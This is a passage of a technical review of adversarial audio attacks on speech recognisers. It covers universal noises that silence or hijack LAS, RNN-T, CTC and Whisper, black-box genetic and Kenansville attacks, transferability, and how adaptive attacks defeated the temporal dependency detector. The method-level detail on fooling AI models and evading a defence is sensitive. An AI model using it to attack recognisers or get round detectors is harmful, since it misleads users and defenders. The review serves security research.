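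Loudness can make universal attacks look more powerful than they are. In *DUAP*, Sun, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested three universal noises on DeepSpeech 2 with a CER threshold of 0.5, and all three succeeded on every recording. But their signal-to-noise ratios ranged from −7 to −22 dB, so the noise carried between 5 and 150 times the power of the speech. At that volume, ordinary noise might well drown out the words too. Two quieter noises, designed by other researchers to mislead speaker identification, passed the threshold on only 6% and 1.3% of recordings.

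### Forcing the same text on every recording

A targeted universal attack asks for much more, since one noise must produce one chosen text whatever the speaker says. Lu and colleagues, at Google, looked for such noises by minimising

Σ over recordings x of loss(x with δ applied, t)

where t is the chosen text and the loss is the one that trained the model in question. They worked through LibriSpeech's 281,241 training recordings in batches of 1,024. The noise lasts four seconds, and its samples may use the full 16-bit range, because Lu and colleagues wanted to know whether such a noise exists and did not try to hide it.

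They applied the noise in two ways. An additive perturbation plays over the first four seconds of the recording and leaves any later speech clean. A prepended perturbation plays before the recording starts and leaves all the speech unchanged.

The three target models are small, with 9 to 10 million parameters each, and all use the same audio network, a 16-layer Conformer. The RNN-T and LAS models add a 1,024-unit LSTM that tracks the text so far. The CTC model has only a simple output layer instead. The table gives results for the 2,620 recordings in LibriSpeech's clean test set.

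| Target text | Model | Success, added | Loudness, added | Success, prepended | Loudness, prepended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "thank you" | LAS | 98.7% | −0.6 dB | 99.9% | −23.5 dB |
| "thank you" | RNN-T | 1.9% | +6.0 dB | 35.7% | −0.2 dB |
| "thank you" | CTC | 0% | +6.0 dB | 0% | −0.3 dB |
| (empty) | LAS | 99.4% | −7.7 dB | 99.5% | −30.9 dB |
| (empty) | RNN-T | 14.7% | +6.0 dB | 41.2% | −3.5 dB |
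| (empty) | CTC | 3.3% | +6.0 dB | 1.3% | −4.7 dB |

At +6 dB the noise peaks at twice the level of the speech, which is as loud as a 16-bit file allows, so the additive attacks on RNN-T and CTC did not fail because the noise was too quiet. Prepended noise does work less well when it is quieter. When Lu and colleagues limited it to −12 dB, its success rate in silencing RNN-T fell from 41% to 29%, and at −18 dB it fell to 3%.

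Training on many recordings is essential. Lu and colleagues also computed additive noises for LAS from single recordings, with the empty text as the target. These noises succeeded 0.7% of the time on the clean test set.

Even against LAS, an attacker has a narrow choice of text. A prepended noise produced "hello" on 99.8% of recordings, and a much louder one produced "carpe diem" on 95.7%. "To be or not to be" reached 67%, but adding "that is the question" cut this to 1.6%, and the attack never produced a 26-word sentence about Sisyphus.

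Lu and colleagues also noticed that the noises contain sounds similar to those of the target phrase, so some of the effect may come from simply playing the phrase. Their control was four seconds of silence. A recording of someone saying "thank you" at the same volume as the noise would have been a stricter control.

### LAS and captured attention

Lu and colleagues blame the attention mechanism for the weakness of LAS. They support this with a map of the attention weights for one altered recording. The weights stay on the beginning, where the noise is, while the model outputs the target text and then the end marker without using the rest of the speech. The explanation is plausible because nothing in the design forces attention to cover the whole recording.

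One map, however, shows only where attention was during a successful attack. The noise might instead act mainly on the LSTM that generates the text, causing it to produce the end marker before attention moves further through the recording. Repeating the attack while forcing attention to advance through the recording would distinguish between these two explanations.

Better evidence comes from Whisper, OpenAI's Transformer recogniser, which also generates text token by token and attends to the audio. Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Muting Whisper*, computed a 0.64-second clip that makes the model output its end marker immediately. When the clip was played before the speech, each of eight Whisper models output no text for more than 97% of LibriSpeech test recordings. A random clip had no effect.

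Raina and colleagues then measured how strongly the first output token depended on each part of the audio, using the size of the gradient. The figures for two of the models are:

| Model and outcome | Dependence on the clip | Dependence on the speech |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny, attack succeeded | 835 | 4.8 |
| Tiny, attack failed | 101 | 192 |
| Medium, attack succeeded | 3,371 | 143 |
| Medium, attack failed | 314 | 803 |

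When the attack succeeds, the clip has a larger total effect than the speech, and when it fails, the reverse is true. The clip leads in successful attacks even though the measure adds up the effect of every sample and the speech has many more samples. This supports the idea of captured attention only indirectly, because the measure uses gradients rather than attention weights. The result does show that the attack can work without any recurrent layer.

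The failures were mostly long recordings. For the tiny model, they averaged 75 words, compared with 18 for the successes. LAS has a related weakness even without an attack, since four seconds of silence before the speech raised its WER from 4.9% to 11.9%.

Newer systems that generate text token by token are still vulnerable to fixed noises. *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder* (2025) reports one noise for each of three target phrases, including "unlock the door". The average success rate across three datasets ranged from 73% to 93%, depending on the phrase, while random noise never succeeded.

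### RNN-T and the corrupted state

When the attacker adds the noise to the speech and targets an empty transcript, success against RNN-T drops sharply once the recording is longer than the four-second noise. The recogniser transcribes the remaining frames, which are clean. Prepended noise works almost equally well at every length, although it leaves all the speech clean. Lu and colleagues suggest that the noise puts the decoder into bad recurrent states, which then spoil the alignment of everything that follows.

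This hypothesis doesn't easily explain the result for the empty text. The only recurrent part of their RNN-T is the LSTM that reads the text so far, and it receives a new input only when the recogniser emits a token. If the recogniser outputs only blanks, the LSTM stays in its starting state throughout. A damaged state therefore cannot explain the 41% success rate for the empty text, unless the model emitted some token that the transcript leaves out.

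The LSTM's state also stays intact in the "thank you" attack. The LSTM takes only tokens as input, so its state after "thank you" is the same as when a speaker really says those words, but that state is wrong for the audio that follows.

A mismatch of this kind may explain both results. In normal speech, the starting state coincides with the first sounds of a sentence. If the noise makes the recogniser miss the first words, its text state is still the starting state when it reaches the middle of the sentence. That combination is rare in training, so the recogniser may continue to output blanks. This conjecture would explain why the success rates for the two targets are similar, since both attacks depend on the recogniser outputting no text during clean speech.

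The noise could also act through the audio network, since a Conformer relates every frame to the others. The same attack failed on CTC, which uses the same Conformer design. This is evidence against that explanation, but it isn't decisive, because each model learned its own weights and the RNN-T version may depend more on distant frames. Repeating the attack with the LSTM replaced by a text network that has no recurrence would show whether recurrence matters.

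### CTC and independent frames

Lu and colleagues attribute CTC's resistance to its assumption that output symbols are independent given the audio. The CTC model does not track the text it has already output, so producing "thank you" during the noise does not stop it from transcribing the speech that follows. To suppress that speech, the attack must make the model output a blank for every later frame based on the audio alone.

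Silencing every frame of a recording is hard. As a rough guide, suppose the noise silences each frame 99% of the time, and failures in different frames are independent. A recording with 100 frames of speech would then be completely silenced with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. At 95% per frame, the probability falls to 0.6%. Real failures cluster, so the true figures would differ, but even a small failure rate per frame greatly reduces the success of an attack that has to control every frame.

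Independence only partly explains the CTC model's resistance to prepended noise. The Conformer still lets the noise influence how the network represents later speech, though in this model that influence seems to be weak. Four seconds of silence before the speech left its WER at 3.6%, while the RNN-T's rose from 2.6% to 4.5%. The audio network therefore learned part of this resistance, and another CTC model might not share it.

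The clean frames after the noise also cannot fully explain why the additive attack failed. About 28% of the recordings in the clean test set last between two and four seconds, so the noise covers them completely. If the attack had worked on only those recordings, its success rate for "thank you" would have been near 28%, but it was zero.

Zong and colleagues did succeed against CTC in the same year. According to *CommanderUAP* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), they used very loud universal noises to force five commands on DeepSpeech, with a success rate of about 99%. With quieter noises, the average fell to 54%. The recordings lasted two to four seconds and the noise lasted four, so no clean speech remained. Zong and colleagues also enlarged the training set one recording at a time, adding another only when the noise worked on all the previous ones. Lu and colleagues trained on recordings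 of every length, including many that a four-second noise could hardly silence, which may have made their noise less effective on short recordings too. The models also differ, so the exact reason for the different results is unknown, but a targeted universal noise is clearly possible against a model with CTC output.

### CTC makes the most errors

Lu and colleagues also ran the untargeted attack of Neekhara and colleagues on their three models, and the order reversed.

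| Model | WER, clean test set | WER, harder test set |
|---|---|---|
| LAS | 76.0% | 100.5% |
| RNN-T | 87.5% | 100.6% |
| CTC | 106.1% | 121.2% |

Under attack, the model that never produced "thank you" had the highest error rates. Without an attack, all three models had error rates below 9%, so differences in ordinary accuracy explain little of the gap.

The CTC model's frame-by-frame output explains both results. Each frame under the noise can add a wrong word piece by itself, and the model has no memory of the preceding text that would favour a plausible continuation. For the same reason, errors in one place don't help the attacker control the output elsewhere. LAS can also stop early, which drops the remaining words but adds no new ones, and deletions alone can't raise the word error rate above 100%.

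The error rates do not measure how much meaning survives. In one LAS example, the speaker says "I really liked that account of himself better than anything else he said". The 22-word output has a WER of 123% but still contains six of the 13 original words, including "anything else he said".

### What this shows about a memory for sound

All three models use a Conformer for the audio, so the Google study cannot show how a recurrent audio encoder, like DeepSpeech's, affects an attack. The models differ on the text side, but recurrence there does not separate the weak models from the strong ones, since LAS and RNN-T have the same kind of LSTM but very different attack success rates. RNN-T and CTC differ in their training loss as well as in the LSTM, so the gap between them does not isolate the effect of recurrence either.

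Attacks on DeepSpeech with very short noises give a better indication of how long the recurrent state carries a disturbance forward. Sun, Zhao and colleagues report that Li and colleagues tried to mislead DeepSpeech with universal noises of less than a second, which had little effect on speech far from the noise. A long-lasting disturbance should have spoiled later words too.

Later designs deal with the distant speech directly. In *SpecPatch*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2022) deliver the command in a patch of less than a second and add periodic noises that stop the recogniser from picking up the user's own words. They derived the method from the way CTC computes its loss, and report 100% success both with audio files and over the air. Sun, Zhao and colleagues put SpecPatch's success with files at over 90%. Their own attack, on Kaldi, similarly removes the original words in a first stage and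 builds the command in a second. Across ten commands, it succeeded on an average of 65% of recordings, and on 50% when played through a loudspeaker.

The most direct test would use a recogniser with a one-directional recurrent audio network and play the noise only before the speech. Except in the few frames whose input windows overlap the noise, the noise could then affect how the speech is processed only through the recurrent state. Neekhara and colleagues attacked a recurrent audio network but only added their noise to the speech itself, and Lu and colleagues put theirs before the speech but did not test a recurrent audio network.

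## Attacking without the model's gradients: genetic search, signal processing and transfer

Most of the attacks described so far need the recogniser's weights, which commercial services keep private. An attacker without them can still learn from the service's answers, exploit weaknesses that many recognisers share, or prepare the audio using a different model.

### Genetic search on DeepSpeech

In *Targeted Adversarial Examples for Black Box Audio Systems*, Taori, Kamsetty and colleagues (2018) attacked DeepSpeech with a genetic algorithm, which improves a pool of candidates by trial and error. Like Carlini and Wagner, they used the first 100 test recordings of Common Voice, but each of their targets was only two words, drawn at random from 1,000 common English words.

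The attack starts with a population of copies of the recording. Each round, or generation, works as follows:

1. Score every copy by its CTC loss for the target, where a lower loss is better.
2. Keep the best copies as parents and draw pairs of them at random, favouring better scores.
3. Build each new copy by taking about half its samples from one parent and half from the other. This step is called crossover.
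4. Mutate the new copy by adding random noise to each sample with probability p. A filter keeps only noise above 7 kHz, where human hearing is less sensitive.

The mutation probability changes after every generation:

p(new) = α · p(old) + β / |current best score − previous best score|

With p at 0.01, α at 0.9 and β at 0.001, p stays at 0.01 if the best score has just changed by 1, but rises to 0.019 if it has changed by only 0.1. The search therefore adds more noise when it stalls. Taori and colleagues call this momentum mutation. With it, small changes that help only in combination can build up before selection removes them.

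Random mutation becomes inefficient near the end of the search, when only a few places in the recording still matter. Once the transcript is within two edits of the target, the attack estimates gradients instead. It changes one sample slightly, runs the recogniser again and divides the change in loss by the change in the sample. A full gradient for a five-second clip would take 80,000 runs, so the attack tests only 100 randomly chosen samples per generation.

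Within 3,000 generations, 35% of the recordings produced the exact target, and 22% did so within 1,000. The final transcripts were an average of 2.3 character edits from the target. Taori and colleagues also report a transcript similarity of 89.25%, but they divide the edits by the length of the original transcript instead of the target's length. For a target of 11 characters, 2.3 edits is an error of 21%.

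The altered audio had an average correlation of 94.6% with the original. If the noise is unrelated to the speech, this corresponds to a signal-to-noise ratio of about 9 dB. That is a lot of noise, although its high pitch should make it less noticeable.

The attack does not need the model's weights, but it does need the probability of every token in every frame to compute the CTC loss. A service that returns only text does not provide these probabilities. They also make the search practical, because a mutation that makes one target letter slightly more likely in one frame improves the score even if the transcript stays the same. If the attacker saw only the text, nearly all the slightly altered copies would get the same score.

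In *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, Olivier and Raj (2022) considered full-sentence targets too hard for a genetic attack on large recognisers and used the attack only to cause errors. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB, it raised the WER by 18 to 20 percentage points on two LSTM models and by 15 to 17 points on two Transformers.

### Kenansville: removing the faintest parts of speech

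Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues (2019), in *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"*, designed an untargeted attack that needs only the recogniser's transcript. They assumed that recognisers rely on faint components of speech audio that people ignore, so the attack removes these components instead of adding noise.

The signal-processing attack first splits the recording into components, using either the Fourier transform, which gives the strength of each frequency, or singular spectrum analysis, which derives the components from the recording itself. It then deletes every component weaker than a threshold, rebuilds the audio and submits it to the speech recognizer. If the transcript has not changed, the attack raises the threshold. If it has, the attack lowers the threshold to find a smaller change to the audio that still alters the transcript.

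Each query halves the range, so 13 queries are enough to find the cut-off among the roughly 8,000 distinct frequencies in a one-second clip at 16 kHz. This shortcut assumes that deleting more components never restores the correct transcript. Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues allowed at most 15 queries, and they say earlier genetic attacks needed hundreds of thousands.

They used altered recordings of the 1,000 most common English words to attack five recognisers: two from Google, Facebook's Wit, Mozilla's DeepSpeech and the older CMU Sphinx. DeepSpeech failed soonest, but every system eventually got at least 85% of the words wrong, at distortions below that of the GSM codec used in mobile calls.

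In a listening test, 61 people transcribed a phone call with some altered passages. Their accuracy averaged 98% on the unaltered speech and 90% on the altered speech. Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues call the difference insignificant because they had set a 1% threshold, but with a p-value of 0.024, it would be significant at the usual 5% threshold.

The attack looks much weaker on whole sentences. Olivier and Raj ran the Fourier version on LibriSpeech, and it barely raised the WER at signal-to-noise ratios above 20 dB. At lower ratios, listeners could easily hear the changes. They suspect that the original study used poorer recordings, which were already hard to recognise. A recogniser also has no context for correcting mistakes in isolated words.

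In another experiment relevant to how far a disturbance spreads, Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues deleted half the components of a single speech sound, about 31 milliseconds long, and compared the words in the transcripts before and after. On a scale where 1 means the same words and 0 means none in common, Wit scored 0.36, DeepSpeech 0.4, Deep Speech 2 0.7 and one of the Google systems 0.78. They estimate that a score of 0.36 means that about seven in ten words were wrong.

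By the same estimate, DeepSpeech gets about six words in ten wrong. Six words take more than two seconds to say, but the altered sound feeds directly into only about 0.4 seconds of the network's steps, so either the recurrent state or the language model must spread the errors further. The language model is a plausible cause because Deep Speech 2, which is also recurrent but was tested without a language model, was affected much less. Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues instead suggest that the cause is the difference between MFCCs and learned filters.

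Relative to each layer's normal output, the word-level attack on Deep Speech 2 changed the convolutional layers most. The change shrank in the recurrent layers, which suggests that recurrence smooths out part of the disturbance. This comparison is only approximate because the layers differ in scale.

The evidence that the attack transfers is indirect. Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues counted an example as transferable if its distortion was at least the average needed to fool a second system, rather than counting how often altered words fooled that system. By this estimate, 42% to 87% of examples made for Google's telephone model would work on the other recognisers, compared with only 3% to 31% of those made for DeepSpeech.

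### Why a chosen sentence rarely transfers

Targeted attacks on DeepSpeech fail when the audio is prepared on a different model, even a nearly identical one. Abdullah, Warren and colleagues trained nine copies of DeepSpeech that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. They made 17,243 examples with Carlini and Wagner's attack, and none produced its target on another copy. Examples also failed to transfer between copies trained with the same seed, because calculations on graphics cards introduce small random differences.

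Adversarial examples sometimes transferred when the target was close to the original transcript. When the target was the recogniser's second-ranked transcript, 6.5% of low-distortion examples and 40% of high-distortion ones worked on other copies of the recogniser.

*A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) argues that the examples failed to transfer because they fit DeepSpeech too closely, and that robust noise matters more than similarity between models. It cites CommanderSong, an attack that added random noise during optimisation and transferred from Kaldi to iFlytek's commercial recogniser. The higher success rate of the high-distortion examples fits this view. But Abdullah, Warren and colleagues also made nearly 240,000 examples that the source model transcribed with over 90% confidence, and none transferred.

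In *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues investigated why adversarial examples transfer poorly between speech recognisers by changing one part of a recogniser at a time. Transfer between full-size models was always 0%, so they built a small model that recognises the spoken digits one to nine and trained five copies of each version.

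| Change to the small recogniser | Targeted examples that transferred |
|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| Learned layers instead of MFCCs | 60% |
| Convolutional layer instead of the recurrent one | 88% |
| One label per recording instead of one per frame | 99% |
| 30 possible words instead of nine | 19% |
| Four words per recording instead of one | 4% |

The recurrent layer matters in this small model, but it cannot fully explain why targeted examples fail to transfer. Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues also trained full-size convolutional recognisers without recurrence, and no targeted example transferred between them.

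The length of the output explains more. If each word transfers independently with a probability of 42%, the probability that all four transfer is 0.42⁴, or about 3%, which is close to the measured 4%. For a 15-word sentence, it would be about one in 450,000. An untargeted attack avoids this problem because it succeeds if the second model gets any word wrong.

Olivier and Raj compared both kinds of transfer on full-size models. For the targeted attacks, a lower WER means greater success.

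| Source model | Tested model | WER without attack | Untargeted: WER against speech | Targeted: WER against target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, CTC | LSTM, LAS | 5% | 121% | 86% |
| LSTM, CTC | Transformer, LAS | 4% | 34% | 108% |
| Transformer, CTC | LSTM, LAS | 5% | 14% | 96% |
| wav2vec 2.0 (960 hours) | wav2vec 2.0 (100 hours) | 6% | 80% | 48% |

The two LSTM models in the first row use the same audio network and differ only in how they produce text. Untargeted noise transferred completely between them, while targeted noise mostly failed to transfer.

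Part of the reason may be that LSTM models are hard to attack precisely even with full access. Carlini and Wagner's attack reached its target on all recordings for both Transformers, at signal-to-noise ratios of 37 to 40 dB. On the LSTM models, it succeeded on 91% of recordings with CTC output and 66% with LAS, and needed far more noise. Untargeted projected gradient descent, however, did more damage to the LSTMs than to the Transformers. Olivier and Raj could not explain why the two attacks differed in this way.

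The wav2vec 2.0 result suggests that self-supervised pretraining, in which a model first learns from large amounts of untranscribed speech, is another factor. In *Watch What You Pretrain For*, Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022) made 85 targeted examples on wav2vec 2.0 and a similar model, HuBERT, at a signal-to-noise ratio of 30 dB. On six other models pretrained on similar data, the output matched between 50% and 81% of the target, measured as 100% minus the WER.

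On CRDNN, a recurrent model without such pretraining, the match was only 5.9%. A Transformer without pretraining did about the same, at 6.5%, so CRDNN's protection did not come from recurrence. The same audio still gave CRDNN an error rate of 86% against the spoken words, and the Transformer 91%. Olivier and colleagues explain the difference by arguing that pretrained models learn to represent speech in similar ways, so a sound that imitates a letter for one often does so for another.

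Fine-tuning a public model does not remove its weakness to adversarial noise. Nafez and colleagues transferred untargeted noise from public models to private fine-tuned versions, and the noise still worked when the fine-tuning used up to 1,000 hours of speech.

### Two attacks from June 2026

The live attack in *Hearing the Unspoken* relies on a language model to guess the speaker's next words. The attacker trains a noise generator with the gradients of one recogniser and can then use it on other recognisers without querying them.

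At the realistic delays of half a second or a second, the guess adds little. Removing it, along with the transcript of the words already heard, lowers the average WER only from 18.1% to 15.6%, compared with a drop from 27.9% to 15.6% when there is no delay. In both cases, giving the generator a transcript of the words actually spoken, instead of a guess, did less damage on average, so the benefit does not seem to come from predicting the words correctly.

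Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, do not add noise to the audio samples. They convert the speech into the features of WavLM, another self-supervised model, change those features, and turn the result back into sound with a vocoder, a network that generates audio:

altered audio = V(E(x) + δ), with ‖δ‖ at most about 10% of ‖E(x)‖

Here E is the WavLM encoder and V is the vocoder. The attack adjusts δ over 50 steps to make the correct transcript less likely on Whisper-small, with penalties for jitter and high-pitched noise. This takes about ten seconds per recording. Without the attack term, the rebuilt audio had a WER of 6.6%, so the conversion causes few of the errors. Ten volunteers transcribed the altered speech with a WER of 5.5%.

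The table shows how both attacks transfer. The figures for *Hearing the Unspoken* are averages over the two realistic delays.

| Attack | Source model | Tested model | WER under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Hearing the Unspoken* | wav2vec 2.0 | wav2vec 2.0 | 18.1% |
| *Hearing the Unspoken* | wav2vec 2.0 | HuBERT | 9.6% |
| *Hearing the Unspoken* | wav2vec 2.0 | Whisper-small | 4.3% |
| Liao and colleagues | Whisper-small | Whisper-small | 75.4% |
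| Liao and colleagues | Whisper-small | Whisper-large | 53.0% |
| Liao and colleagues | Whisper-small | HuBERT | 39.8% |
| Liao and colleagues | Whisper-small | wav2vec 2.0 | 42.1% |

The noise from *Hearing the Unspoken* hardly affected Whisper-small, which has a WER of about 4% without an attack. The paper attributes this to the difference between CTC models and models that write text token by token. Liao and colleagues transferred attacks from token-by-token models to CTC models, but they altered the whole recording, whereas *Hearing the Unspoken* disturbs only three seconds.

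These victim models are all Transformers, and neither study tested a recurrent recogniser. The 86% error rate on CRDNN shows that noise optimised on Transformers can badly disrupt a recurrent model, but that noise covered the whole recording and took 10,000 steps to optimise.

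## Checking the first half against the whole: the temporal dependency defence and its defeat

Carlini and Wagner's attack fits its noise to a complete recording and does not control what the recogniser outputs for only part of it. *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced a detector that exploits this weakness. The detector worked well against the standard attack on DeepSpeech and seemed to withstand attacks designed to evade it, but a slightly different attack defeated it in 2020.

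### How the test works

Temporal dependency here means the relation between successive stretches of a recording. The detector checks it in four steps:

1. Transcribe the whole recording.
2. Transcribe only the first part, usually half.
3. Shorten the full transcript to the length of the partial one.
4. Compare the two texts and flag the recording if they differ too much.

Yang and colleagues give four examples. The last column counts the words that differ after step 3.

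| Recording | Transcript of the whole | Transcript of the first half | Words that differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | then good bye said the rats and they went home | then good bye said the raps | 1 of 6 |
| Attacked, short target | hey google | he is | 2 of 2 |
| Attacked, medium target | this is an adversarial example | thes on adequate | 3 of 3 |
| Attacked, long target | hey google please cancel my medical appointment | he goes cancer | 3 of 3 |

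Even the clean recording does not match perfectly, because the cut damaged the word "rats". The detector therefore needs a threshold above zero, and setting it low causes false alarms.

The researchers attacked 50 recordings from each of two datasets and cut every recording in half. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen attacked recording shows a larger mismatch than a randomly chosen clean one. AUROC does not depend on the threshold. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.0.

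| Method | Common Voice | LibriSpeech |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatch measured by WER | 0.936 | 0.930 |
| Mismatch measured by CER | 0.916 | 0.933 |
| Length of the matching opening | 0.859 | 0.806 |
| Small LSTM trained to spot attacks | 0.712 | 0.645 |

The position of the cut made little difference on LibriSpeech, where the best result was 0.969, using the CER and a cut at four fifths. The detector also flagged every recording from the CommanderSong attack on Kaldi, but this result is hard to interpret because Yang and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for clean songs.

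### Where a mismatch can come from

This test cannot detect attacks on a strictly one-directional network with greedy decoding, because the network uses no future frames. Cutting the recording after frame n leaves the states and output probabilities for frames 1 to n unchanged. Greedy decoding therefore picks the same symbols in those frames, and collapsing them gives exactly the opening of the full transcript. The mismatch is zero for both clean and attacked recordings, so the AUROC is 0.5.

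For the detector to work, sound after the cut must be able to change the text before it. It can do so in four ways:

- **Backward recurrence.** In a two-directional network, removing the end of the recording can change every earlier output.
- **Look-ahead.** The later, one-directional versions of DeepSpeech still read nine future frames. A cut replaces some of those frames with zeros in the last nine steps, which affects about three letters at an ordinary speaking rate.
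- **Window edges.** A cut in the middle of a 32-millisecond window changes the MFCCs there. By itself, this affects only the last frame or two.
- **Beam search.** Later frames can change which candidate text has the highest total probability, even if the earlier probabilities stay the same.

A three-frame example shows the effect of beam search:

| | a | b | blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
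| Frame 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Frame 3 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

After two frames, the most likely text is "b", with a probability of 0.46 against 0.37 for "a". Most of the probability of "b" comes from the alignment b, blank. Another b in frame 3 turns that alignment into "bb", which has a final probability of 0.360 against 0.373 for "ab". The full transcript therefore starts with "a", although the transcript of the first two frames is "b". Greedy decoding returns "b" for two frames and "bb" for three, so its transcripts agree on the first letter.

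Such reversals happen only when two candidates have similar probabilities. Attacks that minimise their noise probably produce more of these near-ties than ordinary speech does, so beam search might help the detector tell attacks from ordinary speech even on a one-directional network.

The detector's code, published as *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples using Temporal Dependency*, narrows down the causes in the original experiment. The program passes the whole waveform to the network and reduces only the number of steps to process, so the windows near the cut appear to contain the real sound from beyond it. This rules out look-ahead and window edges, leaving the backward recurrence and the beam search, which tracks 1,000 candidates.

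### Which version of DeepSpeech

Yang and colleagues almost certainly used a two-directional version of Mozilla's model. They describe their target as a "biRNN based model with beam search", and they reused the decoding set-up from Carlini and Wagner's attack on a two-directional version. Mozilla's latest release in September 2018 was also still two-directional. The name "biRNN" is not enough evidence by itself, because Mozilla kept it in the code after switching to a one-directional network.

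Transcripts from a later study support the idea that the backward recurrence caused most of the mismatch. Liu and Ditzler, in *Adversarial Audio Attacks that Evade Temporal Dependency* (2020), cut recordings at many points and transcribed them with a version of DeepSpeech that they describe as having forward and backward LSTMs. In one recording, Carlini and Wagner's attack produced "hello google please cancel my medical appointment". When Liu and Ditzler removed the last 5% of the audio, the transcript became "elli google pleas i caace hy memalunt".

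Recordings with this target lasted between 4.5 and 7.8 seconds, so the cut removed less than 0.4 seconds. Yet it changed the first word, which was seconds earlier and far beyond the look-ahead. Beam search alone is unlikely to explain errors in nearly every word, so the backward state must have carried the disturbance across most of the recording. This is evidence that DeepSpeech's memory for sound can span several seconds, at least when the noise has left the output close to changing.

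The detector would therefore have lost most of its power on DeepSpeech 0.2 and later. A defender could try cutting the beginning of the recording instead, which changes the forward states. Liu and Ditzler point out that Yang and colleagues did not test this. The cut would also shift the frame boundaries unless it removed a multiple of 320 samples, and Dörr and colleagues showed that a shift alone can break ordinary adversarial noise.

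### Three attempts to evade the detector

Yang and colleagues also tested defences that alter the input, such as rounding the samples, and found that adaptive attacks overcame them. They then designed three adaptive attacks on their own detector, all of which assume the attacker knows how it works.

The segment attack adds noise only to the first half of the recording. It reached the target on 2% of recordings in each dataset. In one example, the target was "this is an adversarial example" and the transcription was "this is an adversarial losin ver". The ending comes from the speaker's words, "lost in reverie".

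This attack mostly failed before the detector became relevant, because the noise could not stop the recogniser from picking up the clean speech after it. Lu and colleagues had the same difficulty with universal noise on a CTC model. The problem persisted here even though the audio network was recurrent and the noise was computed for each recording.

**The concatenation attack** alters the two halves of a recording separately and then joins them. One version splits the target between the halves. The other puts the whole target in the first half and makes the second half transcribe as silence. Both versions failed. In one case, the separate halves were transcribed as "this is an" and "adversarial example", but the joined recording was transcribed as "this is a quantity of people and set to work in a lift", which is close to what the speaker said, apart from the opening.

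Yang and colleagues take the failure as a clear sign that temporal dependency is important. Joining the halves changed the forward state at the start of the second half, so memory may well have contributed. But the frame boundaries probably also moved. The noise in the second half was fitted to frames that began at that half's first sample. In the joined file, a frame starts there only if the first half's length is a multiple of 320 samples, and Yang and colleagues do not mention aligning the cut. In the example, the first half, whose boundaries did not move, kept most of its target, while the second half went back to the original speech. Repeating the attack with an aligned cut would distinguish between the two explanations.

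**The combination attack** optimises both transcripts together:

minimise ‖δ‖² + c · [ℓ(x + δ, t) + ℓ((x + δ)ₖ, tₖ)]

Here (x + δ)ₖ is the first part of the altered recording, tₖ is the corresponding part of the target, and ℓ is the CTC loss. The attack can cover several cuts by adding a term for each. Yang and colleagues tested it against a detector that always cuts the recording in half and one that cuts at a random point between 20% and 80% of the way through. The table gives the AUROC based on the WER.

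| Cuts covered by the attack | Detector cuts at 1/2 | Detector cuts at random |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.607 | 0.889 |
| 1/2, 2/3 | 0.633 | 0.801 |
| 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 | 0.665 | 0.785 |
| 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 | 0.701 | 0.742 |
| 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5, 5/6 | 0.736 | 0.734 |
| Random | 0.880 | 0.873 |

When the attacker knew the exact cut, the detector did little better than guessing, with an AUROC of only 0.518 using the CER. Cutting the same recordings at two thirds instead gave an AUROC of 0.957. Yang and colleagues concluded that a detector with random cuts was robust in all cases.

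The right-hand column gives reason to doubt that conclusion. The random detector's score fell with each extra cut the attack covered, from 0.889 to 0.734, and had not clearly levelled off. The attack also covered no cut below one half, although half of the detector's random cuts fall there. Yang and colleagues' summary of the adaptive attacks includes only the result where both the attack and the detector used random cuts, and the detector did much better there than against five fixed cuts.

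### The joint attack

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined 13 published defences and bypassed all of them. The temporal dependency detector was the only one that did not concern image classification.

They suspected an error in the original evaluation before running any experiment. The combination attack had no limit on the size of its noise, so it should always have succeeded eventually, if only by adding enough noise to erase the original speech. Frequent failures therefore suggested a problem with the attack itself.

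Their own version differs only slightly from the combination attack. It repeats these steps:

1. Transcribe the whole altered recording, and also its first 25%, 50% and 75%.
2. Compute the loss of the full recording for the target t.
3. For each partial recording, count the characters in its current transcript. If there are l of them, compute the loss for the first l characters of t.
4. Add up the losses and adjust the noise to reduce the total.
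5. Once the full transcript matches the target and every partial transcript matches its opening, lower the cap on the noise and continue.

Suppose the target is "open the door" and the first half currently gives "upon it", which has seven characters. The attack then pushes the first half towards "open th". If that half's transcript later grows to eight characters, the goal becomes "open the", so the attacker doesn't have to decide in advance how much of the sentence each part should contain.

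The partial goals always come from the fixed target, not the current full transcript. Early in the attack, the full transcript may still contain most of the original speech, so pushing the first half towards it would work against the other loss, which pushes the whole recording towards the target. Since a successful attack must end with the full transcript equal to the target, the attacker can aim the partial transcripts at the target from the start.

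The attack produced the target transcription and fooled the detector every time, even when the detector cut the audio at a random point. Tramèr and colleagues had hoped that three fixed cuts would be enough to cover the positions in between, and their tests confirmed it.

Evading the defence raised the median peak of the noise only slightly, from 41 to 46 units on the 16-bit scale (12%, or 1 dB). For speech that peaks at 10,000, the loudness of the noise relative to the speech would rise from −47.7 dB to −46.7 dB. Tramèr and colleagues compare this with the modest increase in noise needed to evade simple defences such as rounding.

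They do not name the DeepSpeech version they attacked. The detector would have been weak to begin with on a one-directional version, so we could conclude less about it from an increase of 1 dB. But they obtained the detector's source code from Yang and colleagues, which makes the original two-directional set-up more likely.

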